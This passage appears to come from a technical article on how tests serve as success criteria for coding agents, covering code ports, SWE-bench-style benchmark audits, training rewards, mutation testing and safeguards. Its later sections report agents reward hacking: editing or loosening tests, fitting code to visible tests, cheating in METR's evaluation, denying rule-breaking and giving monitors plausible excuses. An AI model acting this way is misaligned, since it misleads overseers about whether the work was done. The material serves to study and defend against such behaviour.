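The researchers also had agents write Rust tests from the Rust code alone. These tests nearly always scored at least as well as the translated ones, but they are the wrong criterion for a port because their expected results can include the port's mistakes. The translated tests are valuable because their expected results come from the C++ program, provided the agent carries them over faithfully. The agents translating the tests could also see the Rust code, so they could have changed an expected result to match it.

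Pasternak and colleagues recommend treating translated tests as drafts that need careful review. Avoiding translation is often safer. The shop could save the inputs and expected prices from its Python tests in a plain data file, as html5lib-tests does, and write a short Rust program that reads the file and checks each case. A person then has to review only that program and a list of prices. This works for tests that compare outputs, but not for those that depend on the old code's internal structure, which a port may not share.

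### Behaviour the old program never had

An existing suite is a poor criterion for a new feature. Suppose the shop's checkout has no discount yet, and the owner asks an agent to add "10% off orders over $100" and work until the old suite passes. The suite already passes, so the agent could meet the criterion by changing nothing, or by adding a 50% discount that no old test covers. Old tests can catch an accidental change to the price of a $50 order, but someone has to add a test that fails until orders over $100 get 10% off.

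A port can also include features that the existing suite doesn't test. Willison's JavaScript parser gained functions for selecting parts of a page and converting a page to Markdown. The html5lib tests don't cover these functions, so the agent wrote its own tests for them. The library's main claim is that it passes the html5lib conformance suite, but that isn't evidence that the added functions work.

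A feature that is new to one program may already exist in another, along with tests for it. Bun aims to replace Node.js, an older program for running JavaScript that has a large test suite. Sumner and colleagues (2026) report in *Bun 1.4* that Bun now runs 1,517 more of Node's tests on every change than it did before. These are ordinary regression tests for Node, but they describe behaviour that someone still had to build in Bun.

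The software developer Paul Dix, whom Willison also quotes, thinks people underrate the Bun port when they say it was easy because the agents had an old program to compare against. He believes anyone who can build a system for checking the results and direct the agent properly can get similarly complex software from it. That may be true, but Bun's team had spent years building its test suite before the 11-day port began. The shop's old tests don't cover its discount, so the agent can't use them to determine whether an order of exactly $100 should qualify.

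## Reusing tests from past code changes for benchmarks and training

A port can reuse a whole test suite because the new program should behave like the old one. Benchmarks and training sets usually reuse only the tests that a developer wrote for one past change to a public project. The agent gets the code as it was before that change and has to make the change itself. It succeeds if its code passes the developer's tests. SWE-bench works this way, as do many training sets for coding agents.

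### From a merged change to a task

The raw material is a merged pull request that resolves a reported issue and also adds or edits tests. Suppose the shop's repository contains one from last year. The issue said "10% off orders over $100", and the developer changed the checkout code and added a test file. Turning this into a task takes five steps:

1. Separate the developer's tests from the fix, which is everything else in the change.
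2. Restore the code to its state just before the change, in an environment where it runs.
3. Run the tests on the old code, then add the developer's fix and run them again. The two runs show which tests are fail-to-pass and which are pass-to-pass.
4. Give the agent the issue text and the old code, but not the new tests.
5. Run both groups of tests on the agent's finished version, and count the task as solved only if all of them pass.

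Nobody has to write anything new for a task built from a past code change, because the request, a reference answer and the tests already exist. The main expense is getting old code to run, and agents can now do most of that work. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) started from 29.5 million pull requests. About 8.6 million came with tests, and about 806,000 of those also had a linked issue. After the researchers filtered the repositories and tried to install them, 41,349 tasks had at least one fail-to-pass test, and further checks left 32,079. The model calls for installation cost about $1,900, or 6 cents per finished task. Building and testing the candidates took 26,400 machine-hours, or about 49 minutes per finished task.

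### Tests by someone who already had the answer

The third step compares only two programs, the old code and the developer's fix. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this shows a solution can pass the tests, but not that every correct solution will pass or that every incorrect one will fail.

The developer wrote the tests to check a particular change, with the fix at hand. Suppose the shop's developer put the discount in a new function, `apply_discount`, and the tests call it directly. That name isn't in the issue, so an agent that puts a correct discount in `amount_due` fails. The same pull request may also have introduced free shipping, with a test that the agent's version can't pass. And if the developer tested only a $200 order, nothing checks the boundary at $100. The third step can't catch any of these problems, because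 the developer's fix has the right function name, includes free shipping and gives the right price for a $200 order.

OpenAI calls tests "narrow" if they enforce implementation details that the request doesn't specify, and "wide" if they check functionality that the request doesn't mention. Both kinds cause false rejections. OpenAI has since replaced the terms with "overly strict tests" and "underspecified prompts".

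### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove such tasks by creating SWE-bench Verified. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that many faulty tasks had got through. It describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

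| Finding | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| All faulty tasks | 59.4% | 82 |

If the reviewers were right about these 82 tasks, at least 16% of the whole benchmark is faulty. The audit didn't cover the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. Those are less likely to have tests that reject correct fixes, but they could easily have tests that accept wrong ones.

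One narrow test comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for pyreverse, the part of pylint that draws diagrams of a program's classes, to read type hints, which show what kind of value a variable holds. The developer's fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name. If an agent solves the problem without a function of that name, the import fails and none of the tests in that file run.

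The wide example concerns `nthroot_mod`, a function in the mathematics library sympy that finds a number *x* whose *n*th power leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by *p*. According to the issue, the function misses the answer 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. For instance, 289 is 17 × 17, so the answers for *a* = 289 and *p* = 17 should include 0. The pull request fixed three issues and its tests cover all three, but the task description contains only this one. OpenAI found that models often fixed this issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

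A model can still pass a test like this if it remembers the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included a note that Django may have added such a parameter around version 4.1. Narrow tests therefore favour models that have seen the answer, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

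An earlier estimate was much lower. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 to be invalid. They estimated an error rate of about 6% for the whole benchmark by applying that rate to all 85 tasks, and 10% by also applying it to tasks that only one or two systems had solved. The 82 faulty tasks OpenAI found are a larger share of the benchmark than even the higher estimate. Part of the difference arises because OpenAI also examined tasks that its model sometimes solved. But OpenAI's reviewers also found faults in a higher proportion of the tasks they examined (59% compared with 35%), even though Brand and Denain had deliberately judged strictly to get an upper bound.

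### SWE-bench Pro and its repair

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from Scale AI, as a replacement. It has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. People wrote a list of requirements and new interfaces for each task, which should have prevented failures like the one in pylint.

Five months later OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final judgement, which led to 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, and they identified 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. The faults fall into four types:

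| Fault | Usual result |
|---|---|
| Tests enforce implementation details the instructions don't give | False rejection |
| Instructions leave out a requirement that the tests enforce | False rejection |
| Instructions point towards the wrong behaviour | False rejection |
| Tests check too little of the requested feature | False acceptance |

The reviews differed most on tests that check too little. Engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), while the agent review found it in 4.1% (30 tasks). Lenient tests may be harder to notice because a wrong patch that passes leaves no failure to investigate. If so, the first filter probably missed some too, and neither review looked at the 445 tasks that filter let through.

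Models can still pass some broken tasks. The best models had reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, so if about 30% of the tasks are broken, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests, lucky guesses and memorized fixes could all have contributed.

Scale AI then repaired the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that 391 tasks were changed and 89 discarded, together 66% of the original set. This figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because about half of these 480 tasks had faults in the grading setup, such as test runs that could exhaust the computer's memory.

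When the instructions and the tests disagreed, the engineers left the tests unchanged. If a hidden test checked a behaviour that the instructions omitted, they added the behaviour to the instructions. In one task the instructions told the agent to use the name of an application's folder, so two agents reported `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`. The repaired instructions say to remove the ending. If a test depended on how the developer happened to write the fix, the engineers discarded the task, since explaining the test would have given away the solution. They also discarded 33 tasks whose tests were inadequate. One of these tasks called for a new cache, which stores results that the program may need again. The tests covered only the cache's error cases, so a cache that never stored or returned anything would pass.

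A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the developer's fix, then solved each repaired task from the new instructions alone. The repair counted only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This is a good check for false rejections, but it is expensive compared with 6 cents per task. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the review, or about two hours for each of the 200 tasks that the final audits had flagged.

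Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. The score is high partly because the tasks are fairer, but more detailed instructions also make a task easier. For someone choosing a success criterion, the score matters less than how the mismatch between requests and tests was fixed. Dan and colleagues changed the requests to fit the tests, whereas in everyday development a person changes the tests to fit the request. Their approach works for a benchmark because nobody is waiting for the feature, but the shop owner would gain little from a request rewritten to suit last year's tests.

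### When the tests give the reward

The damage that a faulty test does in training depends on how the training method uses the reward. One common method, GRPO, has a model attempt the same task several times and compares the results. If *rᵢ* is the reward for attempt *i* (1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't) and *r̄* is the average for the group, the attempt's advantage, before any rescaling, is

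*Aᵢ* = *rᵢ* − *r̄*

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely.

Zhang and colleagues give an example from pandas, a Python library for data analysis. The task is to add a warning when a program uses a feature that the developers plan to remove, but the issue doesn't specify the wording. The hidden test requires the exact sentence that the developers later wrote. In one group of eight attempts, all added a warning and two reproduced that sentence. The average reward was 0.25, so those two had an advantage of +0.75 and the other six had −0.25. Four of the six failed only because of the wording, but training discouraged them as much as it would have discouraged a wrong program.

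Tests that wrongly reject correct solutions can also reward agents for doing more than the issue asks. In a task from the Python library moto, the tests require a second function that the issue never mentions. Of 40 attempts, 30 did what the issue asked but earned no reward, and the only attempt that earned one went beyond the request.

Training with tests that accept wrong programs encourages agents to write such programs. In another pandas task, a patch passed every test although it ignored one of the options a caller can set. Deliberately looking for such gaps is a different problem, but an agent that makes an honest mistake gets the same reward.

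If every attempt at a task fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from it. A test that no reasonable program can pass therefore mostly wastes computing time. If some correct programs pass a test by luck, the model learns to copy whatever made them pass.

The overall error rate is a poor guide to the damage. *Rate or Fate?*, a theoretical study from 2026, examines learning from noisy rewards. As Zhang and colleagues summarise it, when errors are random, learning depends on the gap

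*J* = P(pass | correct) − P(pass | wrong)

For GPT-5.6 Sol's test suites in the study by Lu and colleagues, *J* is about 0.50 − 0.11 = 0.39, so correct programs would still earn more reward on average than incorrect ones. But errors in tests aren't random, since the same wrong program passes the same test every time, and the model can learn to produce it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) added errors that followed a fixed pattern. Depending on the pattern, learning slowed, stopped early or collapsed, and neither the error rate nor *J* reliably predicted which would happen. The task was simple, so the size of these effects in real coding work remains uncertain.

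### Cheaper ways to make training tasks

Collecting tasks only from pull requests with linked issues leaves most of a project's history unused. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) instead builds 8,135 tasks from individual commits (saved changes to the code). It uses the tests that came with a commit or, if there are none, has a model write some. Another model then writes the issue text, using the failing tests as a guide. In a small comparison, a model trained on 400 recorded solutions to such tasks solved 27.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 28.0% for one trained on 400 solutions to real issues.

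Tests written by models have their own weaknesses. Jain and colleagues also had models write tests to choose between several patches for the same problem. For most problems, fewer than 20% of the tests separated the top-ranked correct patches from the top-ranked wrong ones. For a few problems, up to 10% of the tests were "toxic", meaning they passed wrong patches and failed correct ones. These figures are for the tests used to choose patches, not the tests in the training set.

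Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, reverse the usual procedure. They start with a working project and its existing tests, then insert a bug using a model or simple automatic edits. If at least one test fails, the broken project becomes a task, and the agent has to make the tests pass again. About half of the inserted bugs broke a test. A model writes the issue text after seeing the bug, one of the failing tests and that test's output.

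This arrangement should avoid most failures like the one in pylint, because the tests were written for code that already exists and the agent can see most of the names they use. However, it can't produce tasks that ask for new behaviour, and it doesn't fill gaps in the old tests. The kind of bug also affects how useful the tasks are for training. Models trained on reversed pull requests solved 9.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 5.7% for models trained on bugs that another model had been asked to insert. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) trains a model on past fixes in reverse, so that the bugs it inserts resemble those that people make.

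In *Envs-FORGE* (2026), a model writes the instructions, solution, tests and environment for each task. A task enters the training set only if the solution passes the tests. There is no earlier human request to misread, but the instructions can still omit something that both the solution and the tests assume, and this check wouldn't reveal it.

| Collection | Tasks | Source of the tests | Reported cost | Cost per task |
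|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 50,137 | Existing suites that an inserted bug breaks | $1,360 and about 20 hours of one person's time | 2.7 cents and 1.4 seconds |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | Merged pull requests | About $1,900 and 26,400 machine-hours | 6 cents and 49 machine-minutes |

The SWE-smith total includes the cost of issue texts for only 10,000 of the bugs, so covering all of them would cost somewhat more. Having a person read each task would be too expensive at these prices, so the collections rely on models to judge quality.

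Those judgements are weak. For the 21,336 Python tasks in the first version of *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether human reviewers would consider a task's tests fair. It was right 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. The second version filters out vague issues. When one model applied the chosen instructions to issues that people had already rated, 83% of its objections were right, but it found only 10% of the vague issues. The final filter should find more, because it uses three models and drops a task if any of them objects. The researchers also label tasks with suspected faults, such as names that only the tests reveal, so that users can leave them out.

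### Measured errors and the effect of removing them

Zhang and colleagues audited SWE-Gym, an older collection of tasks from real pull requests. Two models judged every check in the fail-to-pass tests against the issue. If either model suspected that a check was unfair, an agent wrote a different fix that followed the issue. The audit counted the check as unfair only if the tests rejected that fix and the reviewing models considered the fix reasonable. Of the 2,001 tasks, 55% had a test that rejected correct fixes. This figure may be somewhat high. Two of the researchers examined 45 of the suspected checks without knowing the verdicts, and they agreed in only 33 cases that the check required something missing from both the issue and the code.

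The tests also accepted many wrong patches. On tasks kept after the audit, at least 26% of the distinct passing patches broke something that used to work. That figure excludes patches that were only incomplete.

*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) examined 17,861 tasks from R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and a third collection, all of which had passed the usual check on the old code and the developer's fix. An agent wrote plausible but wrong patches from the issue text and ran the tests on them. In 30% of the tasks, such a patch earned the full reward. The team kept only 7,500 tasks, and had to rewrite the issue for 1,233 of these to include what the tests required.

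Many training projects filter with less effort by dropping every task that the model never solves. This removes many faulty tasks. In a sample of SWE-Gym, 74% of the never-solved tasks had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those the model sometimes solved. *The Verification Horizon* also found more low-quality tasks among the unsolved ones. But the model learns almost nothing from tasks on which every attempt fails, so removing them changes little. The faulty tasks that harm training are those the model sometimes solves, and this filter keeps them. In training runs on the unfiltered sample, these tasks supplied about a fifth of the groups from which the model could learn.

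To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 9 billion parameters on sets of 512 tasks, three times per set:

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-bench Pro, repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original tasks, never-solved ones replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |
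| Audited tasks with stricter tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

The audited tasks gave better results than the original ones on both benchmarks, by 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points. However, the results of individual runs overlapped, and results from one small model are weak evidence about training in general. The Qwen Team similarly reports that after it removed tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests, its model improved on two benchmarks and scored about the same on SWE-bench Verified.

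The evidence for removing false acceptances is less consistent. The stricter tests in the last row rejected a quarter of the wrong patches that had passed, yet the scores hardly changed. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports a similar result with a much smaller model and short exercises. Stricter tests removed inflated scores but did little to improve the model's ability. Liu and colleagues, however, report that strengthening the tests did improve their model. They repaired tests on a much larger scale but ran each comparison only once, according to Zhang and colleagues.

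Benchmark scores may not reflect the full benefit. The benchmarks' tests also accept some wrong patches, so a model that has learned to write fewer wrong patches won't necessarily score higher.

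## Checking the tests and keeping the agent from bypassing them

The faulty benchmark tasks had passed a check that ran their tests on two programs, the old code and the developer's fix. Running the tests on a few more programs would have exposed many of the faulty tasks, and anyone who supplies tests can do this before an agent starts work. Tests also need protection, because even good ones are no use as a criterion if the agent can make them pass without doing the task.

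### Four kinds of program to try

The tests are run on the unchanged code first because that code already exists. This is the red step of test-driven development. It exposes any test of new behaviour that passes before the behaviour is implemented, but it shows little about why the other tests fail.

Next, the author runs the tests on a solution known to be good, preferably several times. If the author typed $170 instead of $180 for the $200 order, the good solution fails, and so would every other correct program. A test that fails on only some runs is unreliable. A pass shows only that at least one program can satisfy the tests. For a benchmark, the good solution is the developer's fix, and for a port it is the old program. For a new feature, somebody has to write a rough solution or skip the check.

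Finding false rejections requires correct solutions with different designs. One version of the discount could count in whole cents, another could put the rule in a separate function, and a third could read the percentage from a settings file. All three charge the same amounts, so a test that rejects any of them is checking something the owner never asked for. The extra solutions are most useful if they come from people or models that have seen only the request, like the engineers who solved the repaired SWE-bench Pro tasks. When a solution fails, someone has to work out whether the solution or the test is wrong. Even if every solution passes, the tests may reject a design that nobody tried.

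To find false acceptances, the author runs the tests on deliberately broken programs, all of which should fail. These programs can be crude, such as a checkout that charges everyone nothing, or contain mistakes that a developer might make. Mutation testing generates such programs automatically.

### The mutation check on the discount

Suppose the finished discount program passes the four hand-written tests, and a mutation tool then changes "more than 100" to "100 or more". The mutant still passes the $200 test ("survives" it, in testers' terms) but fails the $100 test, which "kills" it.

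Other small edits give the following results:

| Change to the program | $200 test | $50 test | $100 test | $100.05 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ">" becomes ">=" | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| ">" becomes "<" | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| 100 becomes 101 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 0.9 becomes 0 | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Half up becomes half to even | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

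The $100 and $100.05 tests catch all five mutants between them, but deleting the other two tests would be a mistake. If a program capped the discount at $10, only the $200 test would catch the error, and no single edit in the table produces it. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) notes that rule-based edits, such as swapping one comparison for another, often fail to capture the variety of real faults. Researchers therefore also have models write more realistic edits.

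When a mutant survives, the author can find an order for which the mutant and the original program give different results, then decide what that order should cost. But a tool can only alter existing code, so if the owner wanted gift cards left out of the $100 and the program has no line about gift cards, no mutant will reveal the omission.

Agents' own tests do fairly well on this check. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) inserted 1,962 small bugs into patched code from 271 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The tests that agents had added caught 68.1% of the bugs, compared with 45.6% for the existing regression tests in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's tests for the task. The agents' tests also caught 102 (22.7%) of the bugs that the task tests missed. They could therefore help fill gaps in a test suite, although someone would still have to check their expected results.

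If a model's tests score badly, rewriting the prompt may not help much. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) compared four prompts and ten model configurations on 100 Python classes. The choice of model affected mutation scores about 3.9 times as much as the choice of prompt, but still explained only about 2% of the variation, so measuring a suite is more informative than knowing which model or prompt produced it.

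### Full marks for the wrong rule

None of these checks shows that the expected results are what the person wanted. As with the faulty discount code, a wrong expected result can raise the mutation score and pass the other checks. Suppose the owner wants to charge full price for an order of exactly $100, but the test writer thinks the discount applies. The writer's test expects $90, so it fails on the unchanged code, as it should, and passes on every solution based on the same reading. The suite passes every check, just as one that expects $100 does.

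The checks can't distinguish the two suites because each check depends on somebody having already labelled certain programs correct or broken, and here the labels come from the same misreading as the tests. Only the owner can correct that misreading, and reading the line "$100 order costs $90" would be enough for the owner to do so.

Each source of tests has its own typical weakness, so the most useful check varies:

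| Source of the tests | Check that matters most | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | Broken programs | The author may have forgotten a case |
| Inferred from a request | Several correct solutions, plus a person reading the expected results | The model may have added requirements or filled gaps by guessing |
| Inferred from existing code | Comparing expected results with the request or another independent source | The tests pass on the current code even where it is wrong |
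| Existing suite, used for a port | The old program, with a count of the tests that ran | Some tests may already fail or not run at all |
| Past code change | Several correct solutions, then plausible wrong ones | The developer wrote the tests around one particular fix |

### Passing without doing the task

Even after all these checks, an agent can pass the tests without doing what they are meant to verify. It can change the tests or the settings that determine which tests run, or it can write code that gives the right answers only for the cases it can see. Researchers call this reward hacking, and *The Verification Horizon* lists "visible-test overfitting" among its forms in coding tasks. Agents can also look up a known solution, which is mainly a problem for benchmarks built from public projects.

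It is often hard to tell a shortcut from an honest mistake. A program that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones may just have a bug, and *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that this pattern alone is not evidence of reward hacking.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids the ambiguity by making the tests impossible to pass honestly. It takes 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, with tests that a model has altered to contradict the request. Each task has two versions. If the shop's discount were one of the tasks, the "one-off" version would change the expected price of a $200 order from $180 to $170. The "conflicting" version would keep the $180 test and add another that expects $170 for the same order.

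The researchers instructed the agent to follow the request, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. An agent that obeys will fail the tests, so the ideal pass rate is 0%. To check the altered tests, they ran them on the unchanged code and on the benchmark's original fix, both of which should have failed. They removed the tasks where either one passed, 8.8% of the one-off versions and 3.4% of the conflicting ones.

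GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, which involve a single function. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly changed the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, and on the one-off tasks they usually fitted the program to the altered test.

These rates don't estimate how often agents take shortcuts in everyday work, because every task included tests that contradicted the request, and the agents could edit the tests and submit up to ten times. In a real project, a test that contradicts a vague request may well be the better guide. The instructions in *ImpossibleBench* ruled out that justification, but the models may not always have recognised the contradiction.

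### Measurements on 2026 models

Newer models still take shortcuts on impossible tasks. *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives results from Anthropic's own set of impossible coding problems. Mythos Preview took shortcuts in 37.5% of cases, and in 20.0% when the prompt discouraged them. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 45.0% and 37.5%, respectively. These tasks differ from those in *ImpossibleBench*, so comparing the two sets of results can't show how much models have improved since 2025. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes that model as less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task.

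Cursor, which makes a coding agent, compared models' benchmark scores in a standard set-up and a stricter one. It says its own model's standard score reflected both coding ability and access to known fixes. Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting scored 91.16% in the standard set-up and 82.03% in the strict one. Cursor was measuring its own and competing products, but the nine-point difference is larger than many of the gaps between models on a leaderboard.

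The studies differ on whether stronger models take more shortcuts. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally did, although newer Claude models took fewer than an older one. Cursor saw larger gaps with newer models, except GPT models. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found no clear trend in cybersecurity tasks, where every model tested tried to break the rules at least some of the time. The results probably differ partly because the studies count different things. On an impossible task, a shortcut counts as a pass only if it works, so more capable models have an advantage. AISI counted failed attempts too.

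### One model, three time horizons

Shortcuts can make a measurement almost meaningless. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the evaluation used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

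METR detected a higher rate of cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same agent framework. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. The estimate depends on how those attempts are scored:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
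| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting the attempts as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks legitimately. Counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Leaving them out seems fairer, but that removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which made the interval so wide.

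METR does not consider any of the three measurements robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. OpenAI supplied some of those scores and had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR says it did not change any of its conclusions as a result.

### What the safeguards achieve

The simplest safeguard is to make the tests read-only. In *ImpossibleBench*, this worked particularly well with Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly passed by changing tests, and it did not hurt performance on the normal tasks. But read-only tests can't prevent an agent from fitting its code to them.

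Existing tests need protection as well as new ones. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes training a small coding agent, includes a guide for auditing the agent's runs. The training system overwrites the test files that came with the developer's fix, so an agent gains nothing by editing them. Edits to other test files remain during grading and can hide that the agent broke something that used to work. To prevent this, the final check can run the agent's program with a clean copy of all the tests and their settings, stored where the agent can't write.

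Held-out tests keep an agent from fitting its code to the test cases, because it never sees them. When Zhong and colleagues hid all the tests, the pass rate on impossible tasks fell to nearly zero. But the agents also solved fewer normal tasks, probably because they had lost useful information and feedback. A compromise is to show the agent some tests and hold back others.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, used this arrangement for 30 large programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the held-out tests combine features. For the shop, the visible tests might check the discount and free shipping on separate orders, while a held-out test has an order that qualifies for both. If *s*(visible) and *s*(held-out) are the shares of tests passed, the gap is

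Δ = *s*(visible) − *s*(held-out)

Nearly all the agents did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but the gap between their visible and held-out scores varied widely. With Claude Code, it was about 43 to 48 percentage points. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no held-out ones. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Giving the agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap.

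The study treats the whole gap as reward hacking. By the standard of *Countdown-Code*, some of it may be unfinished or faulty work, which would also explain why weaker models had larger gaps. The researchers argue that a program that meets the specification should pass both suites, and each task has a reference solution that does. But one passing solution can't rule out that the suites reject other correct programs. The cause matters less to someone deciding whether to accept a program, because a large gap means that the visible tests overstated how well it works.

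Held-out tests also have to be inaccessible to the agent. Some of the cheating attempts METR found exposed information about hidden tests, so keeping those tests out of the agent's working folder is not enough.

Alerts are useful if they are specific. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents on tasks that asked for new tests. The agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, so an alert on every edit would have gone off in 88% of steps. The study instead looked for checks removed from existing test files, new markers that skip a test, and cases where the agent's version passed its tests but failed the original ones. It found no cases of the last two.

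Figures from real projects also suggest alerting a person when an agent removes tests, rather than whenever it edits them. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,259 changes in which agents fixed slow code, 472 of which also changed tests. About 44% of those 472 modified existing test cases, but only three removed tests, which is few enough for a person to check easily. Modified tests need a better filter, because many edits are legitimate. The *FrogNano* guide, for instance, does not count a changed test as weakened if the new expected result is what the correct fix produces.

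The last safeguard is to let the agent report that a test is wrong. An agent that may finish only when every test passes cannot finish honestly if one of them is impossible. Zhong and colleagues let agents flag the task for a person and stop. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this option lowered GPT-5's pass rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss on normal tasks. It helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

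The wording of the instructions also matters, but more on small tasks than on large ones. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 passed 92% with a loose prompt and 1% with one that told it to stop and explain any flawed test. On SWE-bench, a similar change of prompt lowered its pass rate only from 66% to 54%. Allowing several submissions raised the pass rate, averaged over all the models, slightly more on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks (from 33% to 38%) than on the normal ones (from 80% to 83%).

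Asking an agent afterwards whether it broke any rules is unreliable. In AISI's tests, models did not consistently admit to breaking rules, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. A second model that reads the record of the work can help. In *ImpossibleBench*, such monitors caught 86 to 89% of shortcuts on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42 to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. For some of the shortcuts they missed, the agent had given a plausible excuse, such as compatibility with older versions.

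### An agent that can loosen its own criterion

Hand-written tests are the easiest to protect, because the agent never needs to edit them. Tests from past code changes are normally hidden from the agent, but the developer's fix is often public, so blocking access to the project's later history is at least as important as hiding the tests. When the agent ports a program, it needs to see the test suite so it can work through the failures. Held-out checks can come from comparing the new program's output with the old one's on random inputs.

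Some tests check a program's output against a recording of earlier output. Developers routinely regenerate these recordings after an intended change, and the current program then passes whether it is right or wrong. In *Merged, Not Measured*, 85% of the test files that OpenAI's agent Codex touched were existing ones it had modified, and most of these were regenerated recordings in a single project. Someone has to compare the old and new recordings to know whether such an update is legitimate.

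Tests that the agent writes for its own task are the hardest to protect. The agent can loosen them without breaking any rule by leaving out a difficult case or changing an expected result to match what the program does. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* found that agents wrote most of their tests after the fix, and that few runs showed a test failing and then passing. After the fix, the agent knows what its code does and can easily write tests that agree with it.

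Locking every test would also preserve the agent's wrong guesses. It is better to have another model write the tests from the request before any code exists, and the owner approve the expected results that settle open questions. The agent can't change those results, but it can revise the rest. A tool then runs both the original and the revised tests on the finished program. If the program passes only the revised tests, a person reads the changes, which might be a single line where the expected price of a $100 order went from $100 to $90.

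## Where the review work falls and what each source costs

The source of the tests largely determines when people do their part of the work and whether that work is writing expected results, reading ones a model wrote, or reviewing finished code.

| Source of the tests | Before the agent codes | After the agent codes |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | Decide the cases and write the expected results | Read the code for quality and for cases nobody considered |
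| Inferred from a request | Read the tests for wrong answers and missing cases | If nobody read the tests, work out which choices the program makes |
| Inferred from existing code | Compare the recorded results with what the program should do | Decide whether each failure is a bug or an intended change |
| Existing suite | Get the tests to run and record a baseline | Read whatever the old tests don't cover |

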